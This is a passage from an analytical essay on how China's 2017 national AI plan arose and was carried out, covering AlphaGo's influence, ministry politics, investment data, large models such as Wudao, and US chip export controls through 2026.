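The first report appeared in October 2016, after the academy's experts had met, so it did not start the drafting, but there were still nine months in which it could influence the text. Chinese readers were paying attention, and Baidu searches for AI jumped again that October. The Tencent book on AI, which researchers at an institute under MIIT helped to write, shows that people close to a Chinese ministry were reading the American documents. It credits the United States with more AI strategies and policy reports than any other country, and describes China as following the United States and Canada in releasing a national strategy.

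It is harder to show that the drafters took particular ideas from the Americans, who had called for long-term research funding, cooperation between people and machines, work on ethics and safety, shared data sets, technical standards and a better-trained workforce. The Chinese plan contains close equivalents, including a shared data library, methods for evaluating AI systems and new university courses. But any competent government planning for AI would probably have listed most of these.

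At least one resemblance between the plan and the White House's publications cannot come from copying, because Chinese experts were discussing the plan's core technologies before the White House published anything. Fudan University, whose professor Feng joined the expert group, listed the research directions that the experts discussed on 1 September 2016. They included AI based on big data, group intelligence, reasoning across different media, unmanned systems, and "hybrid intelligence", which combines people and machines. The same five directions appear in Kania's summary of the technologies in the finished plan, which took another ten months to draft. Any American influence was probably on the parts about education, regulation and ethics.

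Ding treats American influence as a reasonable hypothesis but warns of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that others interpret events as we would. American analysts who find American ideas in a Chinese plan are especially prone to this. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (Min, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) provides independent evidence that China followed the American lead in research. It compared the subjects of AI papers from the two countries and found that Chinese work lagged behind American work until 2018, when the lag disappeared. Scientists who follow American research may well read American policy too, although the study did not examine how officials write plans.

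The drafters could also have encountered Western ideas about superintelligence indirectly, through the reports. The first report discussed superintelligence but concluded that long-term concerns about it should have little effect on current policy. A Chinese official who read it closely would have found no reason to treat superintelligence as an urgent danger or an urgent goal.

### Growth, the science ministry and the companies

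Another explanation is the slowing economy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the plan to the leadership's wider economic strategy, which included Made in China 2025 and a search for "new drivers of growth". The drafters reasoned similarly, predicting that within about a decade AI would become the main force in upgrading Chinese industry. Ding adds that consultants at PwC and McKinsey expected China to gain more from AI than any other economy.

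The economic argument explains why officials welcomed AI, but not why they promoted it when they did. Growth was already slowing in July 2016, when they published a list of national research priorities that did not include AI. Something else must have made it a higher priority that winter.

MOST's search for a role explains more of the timing. In May 2016 it was one of four agencies behind the "Internet Plus" AI plan. By September it had commissioned a much larger strategy from the engineering academy. In the resulting plan, the State Council created an office within MOST to oversee the work and left out the other three agencies. Ding considers this a notable omission in such a comprehensive document, and cites a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who read it as an attempt by MOST to claim high technology for itself. But when the office opened four months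 later, 15 government bodies had a part in it, and the announcement named the NDRC beside MOST.

Ministerial ambition explains who wrote the plan and why it mentions almost every existing science programme, but not why the State Council agreed to it. That explanation and the one based on AlphaGo support each other, because a ministry that wants money and authority has to persuade its superiors that the matter is urgent, and a famous defeat at Go would have helped with that.

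Companies had moved earlier than any of the ministries. The consultancy iResearch examined 168 unlisted Chinese AI companies for its *2017 中国人工智能产业报告* (2017) and found that 20.8% had started in 2014, 34.5% in 2015 and only 16.7% in 2016. The peak came the year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The survey may have missed some of the youngest companies, but these numbers are difficult to reconcile with Kai-Fu Lee's claim that China caught AI fever overnight. Founders had noticed the technology before the match, which may have helped them more by attracting investors and officials than by giving them ideas.

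Investment in AI was also rising fast abroad. Pan, who led AI 2.0, cites CB Insights figures showing that investors put more into AI in the first half of 2016 than in all of 2015. In February 2017 the NDRC agreed to fund a national deep-learning laboratory run by Baidu, whose founder had asked for a national AI programme two years earlier. Quartz considered the laboratory "clearly modeled on DeepMind". If so, officials admired the company behind AlphaGo enough to want a Chinese equivalent.

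### How much AlphaGo changed

The modest view is that AlphaGo sped up an existing project, since much of the plan's technical content and its economic aims were older than the match. On this view, the match also brought the project more senior sponsors and affected how much money they offered.

Others could reasonably give AlphaGo more weight, because rank and money made AI a national priority. In 2015 AI was a minor part of a campaign about the internet, and by July 2017 it had its own State Council plan. Pointing out that the content already existed explains only the least important part of that change.

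The timing also supports this stronger view. Slow growth, commercial interest and MOST's decline had been building for some time, and the American reports came after the work had begun. Of the causes usually proposed, Lee Sedol's defeat is the only sudden event shortly before the academy's commission. The professors' account also supports this view, since it is fairly specific and slightly embarrassing for a government that likes to present its plans as the result of long foresight.

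When the plan came out, Wang Zhigang, the vice minister of science, said in an interview carried by the state-owned news site Huanqiu that China ranked second in the world for AI papers and patents and led in speech and image recognition. But he conceded that it lacked major original achievements and was well behind in basic theory, core algorithms and advanced chips. His remarks give some indirect support to the view that AlphaGo influenced the plan, since AlphaGo was the kind of original achievement he said China lacked. However, Chinese officials make the same complaint about many other fields, so his words do not show that he had the match in mind.

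An argument from timing is also limited to causes that outsiders know about. Scientists may have privately won over a senior leader in the summer of 2016, whether or not AlphaGo had any influence. Pan, who was closer to the project than almost anyone, gave the match only a small role in his own explanation.

AlphaGo probably affected the date and prominence of China's AI plan, but not whether China would have one. More than 60 countries have issued AI policies, according to an OECD count that Min and colleagues cite, and Go is especially important in very few of them. China has large technology companies and a habit of planning, so it would almost certainly have issued a plan too. Without the match in Seoul, the plan might have come a year or two later, perhaps as another joint document from competing ministries.

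## What the 2017 plan said and what followed, 2017–2022

The State Council opened its July 2017 plan by saying that AI would profoundly change human life and the world. Xi Jinping had used almost the same words in July 2016, according to Tan Tieniu's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (2018), a lecture to legislators by a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. If Tan has the month right, Xi was calling on China to take the high ground in AI four months after the Seoul match, the same month officials published a list of megaprojects that left AI out. The decision to add AI to the list the following winter may well have come from him.

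### Competition, growth and the targets

DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) lists international competition first among the reasons for the plan. It describes AI as a strategic technology that the main developed countries are using to become more competitive and protect their security. It says China's own security had become more complicated, so the country had to plan nationally and build a "first-mover advantage".

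The plan seems to use "first-mover advantage" to mean an early position in new markets, though that passage alone could be read to mean that the first country to build a powerful enough AI would win. The market reading fits the proposed measures, which include patents, technical standards and help for Chinese companies expanding abroad. The plan goes straight on from that passage to the slowing economy, which needed a new source of growth, and then to ageing, pollution and public services. It also predicts that AI will detect changes in the public's mood early enough to help keep society stable. Later it calls for smart orchards, smart courts and wearable health monitors.

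The plan has three stages, each with targets for industry and for regulation.

| By | Technology | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | 150 billion | 1 trillion | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies | 400 billion | 5 trillion | First AI laws, and a system for assessing AI security |
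| 2030 | World's main centre of AI innovation | 1 trillion | 10 trillion | More complete laws and norms |

To meet these targets, the core industry would have to grow by about 22% a year from 2020 to 2025 and about 20% a year after that. That growth is fast but very steady. A planner who expected a machine with general intelligence before 2030 would have had reason to set targets that rose much faster towards the end.

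The 2017 plan gave no total budget. It told officials to make full use of existing funds and laboratories, and called for the market to provide most of the money.

### Where the plan comes closest to AGI

The research programme lists eight areas of basic theory. Five are the AI 2.0 directions that the engineering academy's experts had discussed in September 2016. The drafters added three that they hoped might change the whole field: advanced machine learning, computing modelled on the brain, and quantum computing.

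The first item ends with a call for mathematical models and theories of general AI, as one subject among several in research on big data. The Chinese term is *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which DigiChina translated as "common AI" rather than "general AI". The phrase gives some support to the Jamestown Foundation's claim that AGI has been a state research target since 2017, but it was a very small target, with no deadline, laboratory or budget of its own.

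In a passage on hybrid intelligence, the plan calls for systems whose learning and reflection would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". In such systems a person works with the machine and stays "in the loop", so the combination was expected to outperform a human. The plan does not suggest anywhere that one very capable system could give its owner lasting power over other countries.

The section on military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology between civilian and military organisations, is only a paragraph long. It calls for universities, companies and the arms industry to exchange AI research and share laboratories and standards. According to Triolo and Goodrich, three military organisations had seats in the office that carried out the plan. In early 2018 the defence ministry set up two research centres for AI and unmanned systems, which soon had more than 100 researchers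 each, as CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) reports. These are serious commitments to military AI, but they show more belief in better drones and faster command than in AGI.

On law and ethics, the plan calls for rules on liability, privacy and the conduct of designers, and for platforms to test AI products. It tells officials to concentrate on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. It comes closest to the loss-of-control argument when it lists "robot alienation" as an international problem worth studying. The Chinese word, *yihua*, is the Marxist term for alienation, but it can also mean turning into something alien to its original nature, so the phrase may refer to robots that turn on their makers. The plan does not explain the phrase, however, and never mentions machines that resist correction or the difficulty of giving a machine the right goals. The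 phrase is too brief to show that anyone involved had read the safety literature, especially since science fiction could have suggested the same idea.

### Three readings of the plan

Rogier Creemers, of the Leiden Asia Centre, and colleagues translated the plan and published three different readings of it. Creemers called it a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot". Unlike the Apollo programme, which had one goal and a clear test of success, the plan had a long list of goals and, apart from spending money, little explanation of how to reach them. He compared it to China's earlier drive to put government online, which had mixed results. Officials had expected that drive to improve public services and let Beijing see what local officials were doing. Creemers also thought it was a mistake to see the AI plan merely as a ploy for world domination.

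Paul Triolo and Graham Webster focused on the science ministry's effort to stay relevant. They doubted that its officials could lead the field in practice, because private companies had the data and could pay for the best people. They thought Chinese companies would be among the world's leaders in several uses of AI by 2030, perhaps without help from the plan.

Elsa Kania saw the plan as a bid for strategic leadership, arguing that China's leaders regarded AI as central to international competition. She pointed to research that might change the field, such as brain-inspired and quantum computing. She wrote that the plan was unlikely to be only rhetoric, because its agenda was so detailed and backed by large sums. She thought China might eventually overtake the United States.

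These readings are compatible, since a ministry can write a muddled plan for its own benefit and still serve leaders who want to win. Kania's reading is the most relevant to whether Beijing saw AI as decisive, but even she described a country gaining strength from many technologies, in policing and manufacturing as much as in war.

### Carrying out the plan

The government's first steps support Triolo and Webster's view. In November 2017 the science ministry appointed an advisory committee under Pan Yunhe, the engineer who had led AI 2.0. Only five of its 27 members came from companies. The ministry also named a "national team" of four companies and gave each a field: self-driving cars for Baidu, smart cities for Alibaba, medical imaging for Tencent, and speech for iFlytek. Triolo and Goodrich point out that all four companies were already doing this work, and they think officials were keen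 to take credit.

Other ministries followed with their own plans and lists. In April 2018 the education ministry issued the *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education* (the title of CSET's English translation), which aimed to train many more AI specialists by 2030. The planning commission, the NDRC, chose 14 AI projects to support in 2018. Six of them involved voice recognition or computer vision, including face recognition, and none of the 14 was an attempt at general intelligence.

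Local governments moved fastest. Shanghai published its plan in November 2017 and signed an agreement with 15 AI organisations a month later. A development zone in Wuhan set aside 200 million yuan a year for recruitment and innovation. Beijing announced an industrial park in an outlying district, but Triolo and Goodrich expected AI companies to avoid it because those companies preferred to be near one another. The leadership had made AI a priority, so local officials had a strong incentive to announce something, whatever they thought of the technology.

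Much of the public money went through guidance funds, most of which had nothing to do with AI at first. Singer and Sheehan trace this system to 2005 and report that governments created an average of 238 of them a year between 2013 and 2018. The 2017 plan directed the funds toward AI. Private investors stayed near the coast, but the funds were spread more widely, so the state could finance AI companies in inland provinces.

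Nobody outside the government knows how much the state spent. CNAS put national and local spending in the tens of billions of dollars, and noted that at least two regional governments had each promised 100 billion yuan (about $14.7 billion). By late 2019 an American think tank doubted that research spending was nearly so high, according to The Star's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* (2019). The two claims may not conflict, since a regional fund can also pay for buildings and subsidies. Local governments also announce totals they hope to reach over many years, partly with private money.

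### The jump from 11 to 48 percent

China's rising share of the money raised by AI start-ups worldwide did more than any other figure to persuade foreigners that the plan was working. Ouyang (2018), in *Nation takes big strides in funding AI firms*, reported that the share had risen from 11.3% in 2016 to nearly half of the $15.2 billion raised in 2017. The figures came from CB Insights, an American company that tracks investment. Other accounts give the 2017 share as 48%, against 38% for the United States.

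The plan cannot have caused much of this rise. The State Council released it in late July 2017, and large deals take months to complete. Triolo and Goodrich note that the number of deals was already rising in early 2017.

The size of the jump is also doubtful. CB Insights' percentages imply that Chinese start-ups raised about $0.7 billion in 2016 and $7.3 billion in 2017, a tenfold increase. PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (2026), which uses a different database, shows the total only doubling. ATM Marketplace's *China edges out US in AI investment* (2018) reports a third count, by the consultancy ABI Research, and China Money Network (2018) published a fourth, far higher than the others.

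| Count | Raised by Chinese AI start-ups in 2017 | Deals | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB Insights, from Ouyang | about $7.3 billion | not given | 48% |
| ABI Research, from ATM Marketplace | $4.9 billion | 19 | about 46% |
| PitchBook | $11.5 billion | 932 | not given |
| China Money Network | $27.7 billion | 369 | 70% |

Most of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of an AI company. CB Insights included ByteDance, the owner of the news app Toutiao, which had raised $3.1 billion by December 2017, according to TechNode (2017). ByteDance uses machine learning to choose what its readers see, but an analyst could just as well call it a media company. Excluding it could remove a large part of the national total. ABI's count depended heavily on a few giant deals. The average Chinese investment was about $258 million, compared with $28 million for the average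 American one.

Chinese AI companies attracted much more money in 2017, and by some counts more than American ones, but the lead did not last. The South China Morning Post's *China’s AI start-ups are closing more funding deals* found that Chinese companies' share of the money fell after 2017, while their share of the deals grew.

### Two lectures in October 2018

In autumn 2018, scientists spoke about AI to both the legislature's leading members and the Politburo. Tan lectured at the legislature's 26 October meeting, according to CCAS's *NPC Standing Committee Has Study Session on AI*, and the Politburo held its study session five days later.

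Tan published the full text of what he told senior officials. He said that existing AI could do single tasks, sometimes better than people, but that general AI was "still in its starting phase" and had a long way to go. He considered the move towards general AI inevitable and gave foreign examples, including a 2016 American government research plan and the ambitions of Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind. He also said that plans for developing any scientific discipline should set realistic goals, because unrealistic ones had caused several of AI's earlier slumps.

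Tan was equally skeptical of alarm about AI. He described a "devil camp" of people who thought AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Later he listed several misconceptions that he thought would harm the field, including the belief that robots would rule the world within 30 years and enslave humans. But he also cited a report by Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and others on malicious uses of AI, mentioned the Asilomar principles, and asked for faster legislation.

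He also cited a second Oxford report, which found that China had about half of America's AI capability. This was almost certainly Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, published by the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom then directed. So work from an institute at the centre of the AI safety community reached Chinese legislators, partly as evidence that China was behind. People who fear attention hazards could reasonably cite this. But the state had adopted its plan 15 months earlier, and Tan also cited similar findings from consultants, publishers and LinkedIn.

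The boldest claim in the lecture is that "whoever leads in AI will be the ruler of the world". Tan puts it in quotation marks but doesn't name a source. Vladimir Putin had said much the same to Russian schoolchildren in September 2017. The idea that leadership in AI would decide world power had thus reached Chinese officials, most likely from Putin.

The public knows much less about the Politburo's session. Gao Wen, a specialist in image processing who sat on Pan's advisory committee, gave the lecture. The readout omits its contents but reports Xi's speech at length. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), Xi compares AI to the lead goose of a flock, because it would pull other technologies along, and says it would help China gain the initiative in global scientific competition. He wanted the most important technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". Most of the rest of the speech concerns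 productivity, new industries, healthcare, schools and government services. Xi also asked officials to analyse and prevent potential risks, and repeated the plan's formula that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable.

CNAS based its 2019 report on four trips to China and talks with officials, and concluded that Xi considered leadership in AI critical to the future balance of military and economic power. The readout supports that conclusion, but not a similar claim about AGI, which Xi does not mention.

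### Large models before ChatGPT

In November 2018, soon after the Politburo's session, the science ministry and the Beijing city government backed a new non-profit laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). It brought together researchers from Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and companies such as Baidu.

In May 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3, a large language model that Chinese AI developers then tried to match. A large language model is a neural network that learns from an enormous collection of text to predict the next word. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns. Earlier programs had usually needed extra training for each new task, but GPT-3 could often translate or answer questions after seeing a few examples.

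BAAI began its own series that October, called Wudao, roughly "enlightenment". It released the first version in March 2021 and a second that June. Wudao 2.0 handled images as well as text and had 1.75 trillion parameters, exactly ten times as many as GPT-3, the model BAAI was almost certainly measuring itself against. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, led a team of about 100 people. BAAI's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, presented large models as the way to reach AGI.

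Wudao's parameter count made it look more impressive than it was, because BAAI used a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each piece of text through only a few parts of the network. GPT-3 used all its parameters every time, so a trillion parameters in BAAI's design need far less computing power than a trillion in GPT-3's. BAAI claimed record results on several standard tests, but few outsiders could try the model, and it never became a widely used product. Huawei and Baidu also built models larger than GPT-3 in 2021, with 200 billion and 260 billion parameters.

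A second laboratory, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, took a different approach. Zhu Song-Chun returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to found it, with support from the city and its two leading universities. Zhu distrusts the method behind GPT-3. He compares models that learn from huge amounts of data to parrots, and would rather build something like a crow, which can solve a new problem from very little experience.

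Chinese public money was therefore funding research on general intelligence at least two years before ChatGPT. Wudao owed its timing to an American product, and OpenAI's founders had set up their company partly because they worried about dangerous AI, so the safety community contributed indirectly. But the interest in general intelligence came from scientists, one ministry and one city. Singer and Sheehan write that Chinese policymakers had not yet seen the potential of generative AI, and the leaders' next actions fit that judgement.

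### Why the state turned on its technology companies

In November 2020 regulators called off the public share sale of Ant Group, the payments company linked to Alibaba, at the last minute. In 2021 they fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in New York. State bodies took board seats at some companies. Alibaba had been on the national AI team for about three years when this began.

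Most of the motives had little to do with AI. Xi was campaigning against inequality, the Party wanted tight control in its centenary year of 2021, and a few entrepreneurs had become very powerful. The state was just as harsh on other industries and nearly destroyed private tutoring.

AI did create one problem of its own for the Party, which was used to deciding which news story came first. Apps such as Toutiao and Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese version of TikTok, used algorithms to choose different news and videos for each of their hundreds of millions of users. Deepfakes, convincing but false images and recordings, worried officials for a similar reason. The internet regulator, the CAC, already policed online content, so it took charge of algorithms too.

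Singer and Sheehan attribute the timing to confidence. The economy grew by 8.4% in 2021, Chinese companies led the world in face recognition, and many in the Party thought China had largely caught up with the United States, so control seemed to carry little risk. CNAS had found the same confidence in mid-2018, when a Tsinghua University study described AI as a race between "two giants", though officials admitted serious weaknesses in chips, software and top talent. The explanation is plausible, but Singer and Sheehan fit it to a cycle they see in all Chinese AI policy since 2017, and a few years of events can fit many patterns. The campaign against monopolies and inequality might have come at the same time even if officials had been less confident.

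The crackdown is good evidence of how leaders ranked AI. If they had believed that AGI was near and would settle the contest with America, they would have had strong reason to spare the companies most able to build it. They may not have connected a shopping company with AGI, but that would also suggest they were not thinking about AGI much. Investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell from $23.3 billion in 2021 to $12.1 billion in 2022, according to PitchBook. The crackdown explains only part of that fall, because lockdowns and a worldwide drop in technology shares also contributed.

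The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They required companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations, and many apps added the option. They also required companies to spread "positive energy", which is too vague to enforce. Companies had to register their algorithms with the CAC, and its officials learned from this what to ask an AI developer and which changes were technically possible. Rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023 and required labels on AI-generated content. Singer and Sheehan note that both sets of rules dealt mainly with the flow of information, while Western discussion was turning to other kinds of safety.

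## US chip export controls and Chinese attention, 2018–2026

On 7 October 2022 the American government stopped sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, at a time when Chinese leaders showed little interest in generative AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks later, so it is hard to tell which event turned Beijing's attention to large models. Safety advocates may also have influenced Beijing indirectly through the controls, because some of the officials behind them had worked at an institute that a major funder of AI safety had paid for.

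### Why large models need special chips

As a common rule of thumb, training a large language model takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, needed roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020, can do at most 312 trillion operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A single A100 would have taken about 80 years to train GPT-3, and a thousand of them about a month.

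The thousand chips must exchange results constantly, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip. Running a finished model, called inference, depends more on how fast a chip can read from its memory. American officials have used all three speeds to decide which chips China may buy. They can also block sales from other countries, because the factories that make advanced chips, especially those of Taiwan's TSMC, rely on American software and machines.

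### From ZTE to the October 2022 rules

The first shock, which was unrelated to AI, came in April 2018, when the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, for seven years. ZTE had broken sanctions on Iran and then misled officials about punishing the staff responsible. It depended so heavily on American chips that it halted its main operations within a month. The Trump administration lifted the ban that July, after ZTE agreed to a $1 billion fine.

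In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. In 2020 it extended the restriction to foreign factories that use American tools, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips, including its Ascend AI processors. American officials worried mainly about espionage through 5G networks and Huawei's dealings with Iran. In October 2019 the department also listed several Chinese AI companies over the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, including iFlytek, a speech-recognition company on China's AI "national team".

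The October 2022 rules covered all of China instead of named companies. They restricted any chip with both a performance score of at least 4,800 and a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works with. The A100 met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 (312 × 16) and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The rules also restricted chips for very large supercomputers, machines for making advanced chips (including processors at 14 or 16 nanometres and below), and the work of Americans in Chinese factories that made such chips.

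Nvidia responded with the A800 and later the H800, which were just as fast but had slower links. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test to close this loophole. It kept the score of 4,800, now called total processing performance (TPP), and added a limit for smaller chips, which need a licence if they reach 1,600 TPP and have at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre. Without this density test, a company could have sold one powerful chip as several weak ones. Nvidia then designed the H20, which fell just short of a further threshold of 2,400 TPP. The H20 is poor at training for its price, but its fast memory makes it good at inference.

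| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed until April 2025, and again from that summer under licence |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Restricted until January 2026, then open to case-by-case licences |

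In December 2024 the department restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need, if it had more than 2 gigabytes a second of bandwidth per square millimetre. It also added 24 types of chip-making equipment and 140 organisations to its lists. The next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In its final month, January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to most of the world, but the government never enforced it.

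### The H20, the H200 and rented computing

The second Trump administration at first tightened the controls further. In April 2025 it required a licence to export the H20 to China, and Nvidia warned that it could lose $5.5 billion on unsold stock and commitments. The administration reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. In December, after a summit with Xi, Trump said Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved customers in China.

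Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. Sales to China could not exceed half the number of chips sold for use in the United States. Independent laboratories had to test the chips in the United States, and the government charged a 25% tariff as they passed through the country. Chips qualified if they had a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. An American licence did not guarantee delivery, because Beijing was now restricting imports of the same chips.

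Chinese companies had meanwhile started renting computing power abroad. The October 2023 rule banned exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly cover a data centre in Malaysia that rented time on its chips to a Chinese company, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers of AI chips.

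In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, published a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced US chips. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for chips going to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

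Two days earlier Nvidia had said it was no longer shipping the H200 and related chips to China. It gave no reason, and had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that the Chinese readout did not mention chips, while Trump told Fox News that China might get Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones existed. On 3 December senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips smuggled into China (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

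### Self-reliance in chips

China wanted its own chip industry well before the ZTE ban. It had set up an investment fund in 2014 and included chip targets in Made in China 2025. The ban made the goal more urgent. Ten days after it began, Xi visited chip makers in Wuhan and compared chips to the human heart, saying that a large body is not strong without a strong heart. In May 2018 he told the two scientific academies that China could not get the core technologies it needed by asking, buying or begging. That October he told the Politburo that China needed the same self-reliance in AI, extending an argument he had been making about chips for six months.

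China put more money into its state chip fund after each round of US action. The government raised about 204 billion yuan for the fund's second round in 2019, the year US restrictions cut Huawei off from suppliers. In May 2024 it set up a third round with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), slightly more than the first two combined. The six largest state banks supplied about a third of it. The amounts would probably have grown anyway, since the fund was always meant to continue, but banks that had stayed out of the earlier rounds had to join the third.

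Beijing also began to reject American chips that Washington allowed China to buy. Two weeks after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume in July 2025, the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had just said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, which probably added to Beijing's resistance. Later that year, according to Reuters, officials told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips and to remove foreign ones from any project less than 30% complete.

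The government treated the H200 much the same way. In July 2026 it told companies they could have limited numbers for training but should use Chinese processors for inference. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries in August, to ByteDance and Tencent. By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld permission to import them in bulk, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. The price of a server with eight H200s had tripled in a year, to over 6 million yuan ($900,000), a clear sign that the companies wanted more.

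Huang argues that export controls created this determination by shielding Chinese chip makers from competition. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, replies that China will build its own chips "one way or another", and that selling it American ones in the meantime only helps it. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports both positions and notes Nvidia's financial interest. Amodei has an interest too, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. The state set its targets before the ZTE ban, which supports Amodei's view of its intentions. Huang's argument is stronger for Chinese companies, which had bought foreign chips for years despite official encouragement to buy Chinese ones. The controls gave them a practical reason to work with Huawei.

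The companies say the chip shortage limits them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that its problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. DeepSeek trained its best-known models on H800s, which it could buy legally only because the 2022 rules had left a gap. When the remote-access rule came out in 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

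*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, describes China's chip shortage as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Engineers at the conference estimated that Huawei's processors were about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and said that the most advanced Chinese models still trained largely on Nvidia hardware abroad. To compensate, Huawei linked 8,192 of its weaker chips into one machine. This works for training, though at extra cost, but does much less to make inference cheaper.

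### What Beijing could infer about AI

A government that gives up billions of dollars in exports to keep a product from a rival must think the product is important. Chinese officials could have concluded from the controls that Washington expected advanced AI to decide the balance of power, and that China should expect the same. The controls could therefore have created the attention hazard without any essay or lecture about AI's importance.

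In 2022, the US Commerce Department justified the controls by saying that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to track its own citizens. An official in Beijing could take these reasons at face value and learn nothing about AGI. In early 2025, the department singled out two developers of large models, adding the start-up Zhipu and BAAI, the Beijing laboratory that had built Wudao, to the Entity List, but it still cited military uses.

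American signals have also been inconsistent. Transformer reports that several of Trump's advisers rejected the idea that AGI was close, and thought America would win by getting the world to use its technology. A Chinese analyst could reasonably have read the sale of H200s as a sign that Washington no longer thought the chips decisive. Then in November 2026 BIS (2026) announced its remote-access rule as a measure to protect "American Super Intelligence Technology". The phrase may reflect Trump's taste in names more than a theory of AGI, but its use in a US regulator's headline could draw Chinese officials' attention to superintelligence without philosophers having to point it out.

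China's public replies have been about trade. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said that Washington had stretched the idea of national security and disrupted supply chains, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. In July 2026, Xi made a milder form of the complaint that Washington had stretched the idea of national security. That September, a senior official called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with America, Mint (2026) reports, which is closer to what the theory predicts. But the official said this four years after the first rules, and after ChatGPT, DeepSeek and many other developments.

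The chips in Hong Kong are better evidence of Beijing's priorities than the statements. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. 600,000 H200s are nearly 300 times as many chips, and each is more powerful. Leaders who thought they were in a close race to AGI would have had strong reason to let them in. Beijing instead accepted slower progress in the short term to reduce its dependence on US chips.

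The stockpile can be reconciled with a belief in AGI. Chinese companies could still use powerful chips abroad, and James reports that most of their H200 allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Leaders may also expect a long contest that a country relying on its rival's chips would eventually lose. Both points weaken the inference, but the refusal still doesn't look like the behaviour of a government rushing to build AGI.

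### The controls or ChatGPT

The October 2022 rules came only eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, so timing alone cannot separate the effects of the two on Chinese state attention to AI. Eight weeks is too short for a large state to change course. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, the science ministry took until the summer to commission a strategy. The Party opened its five-yearly congress nine days after the rules, and Xi's report called for victory in the battle for core technologies and listed AI as one of several new industries. But officials had spent months drafting the report.

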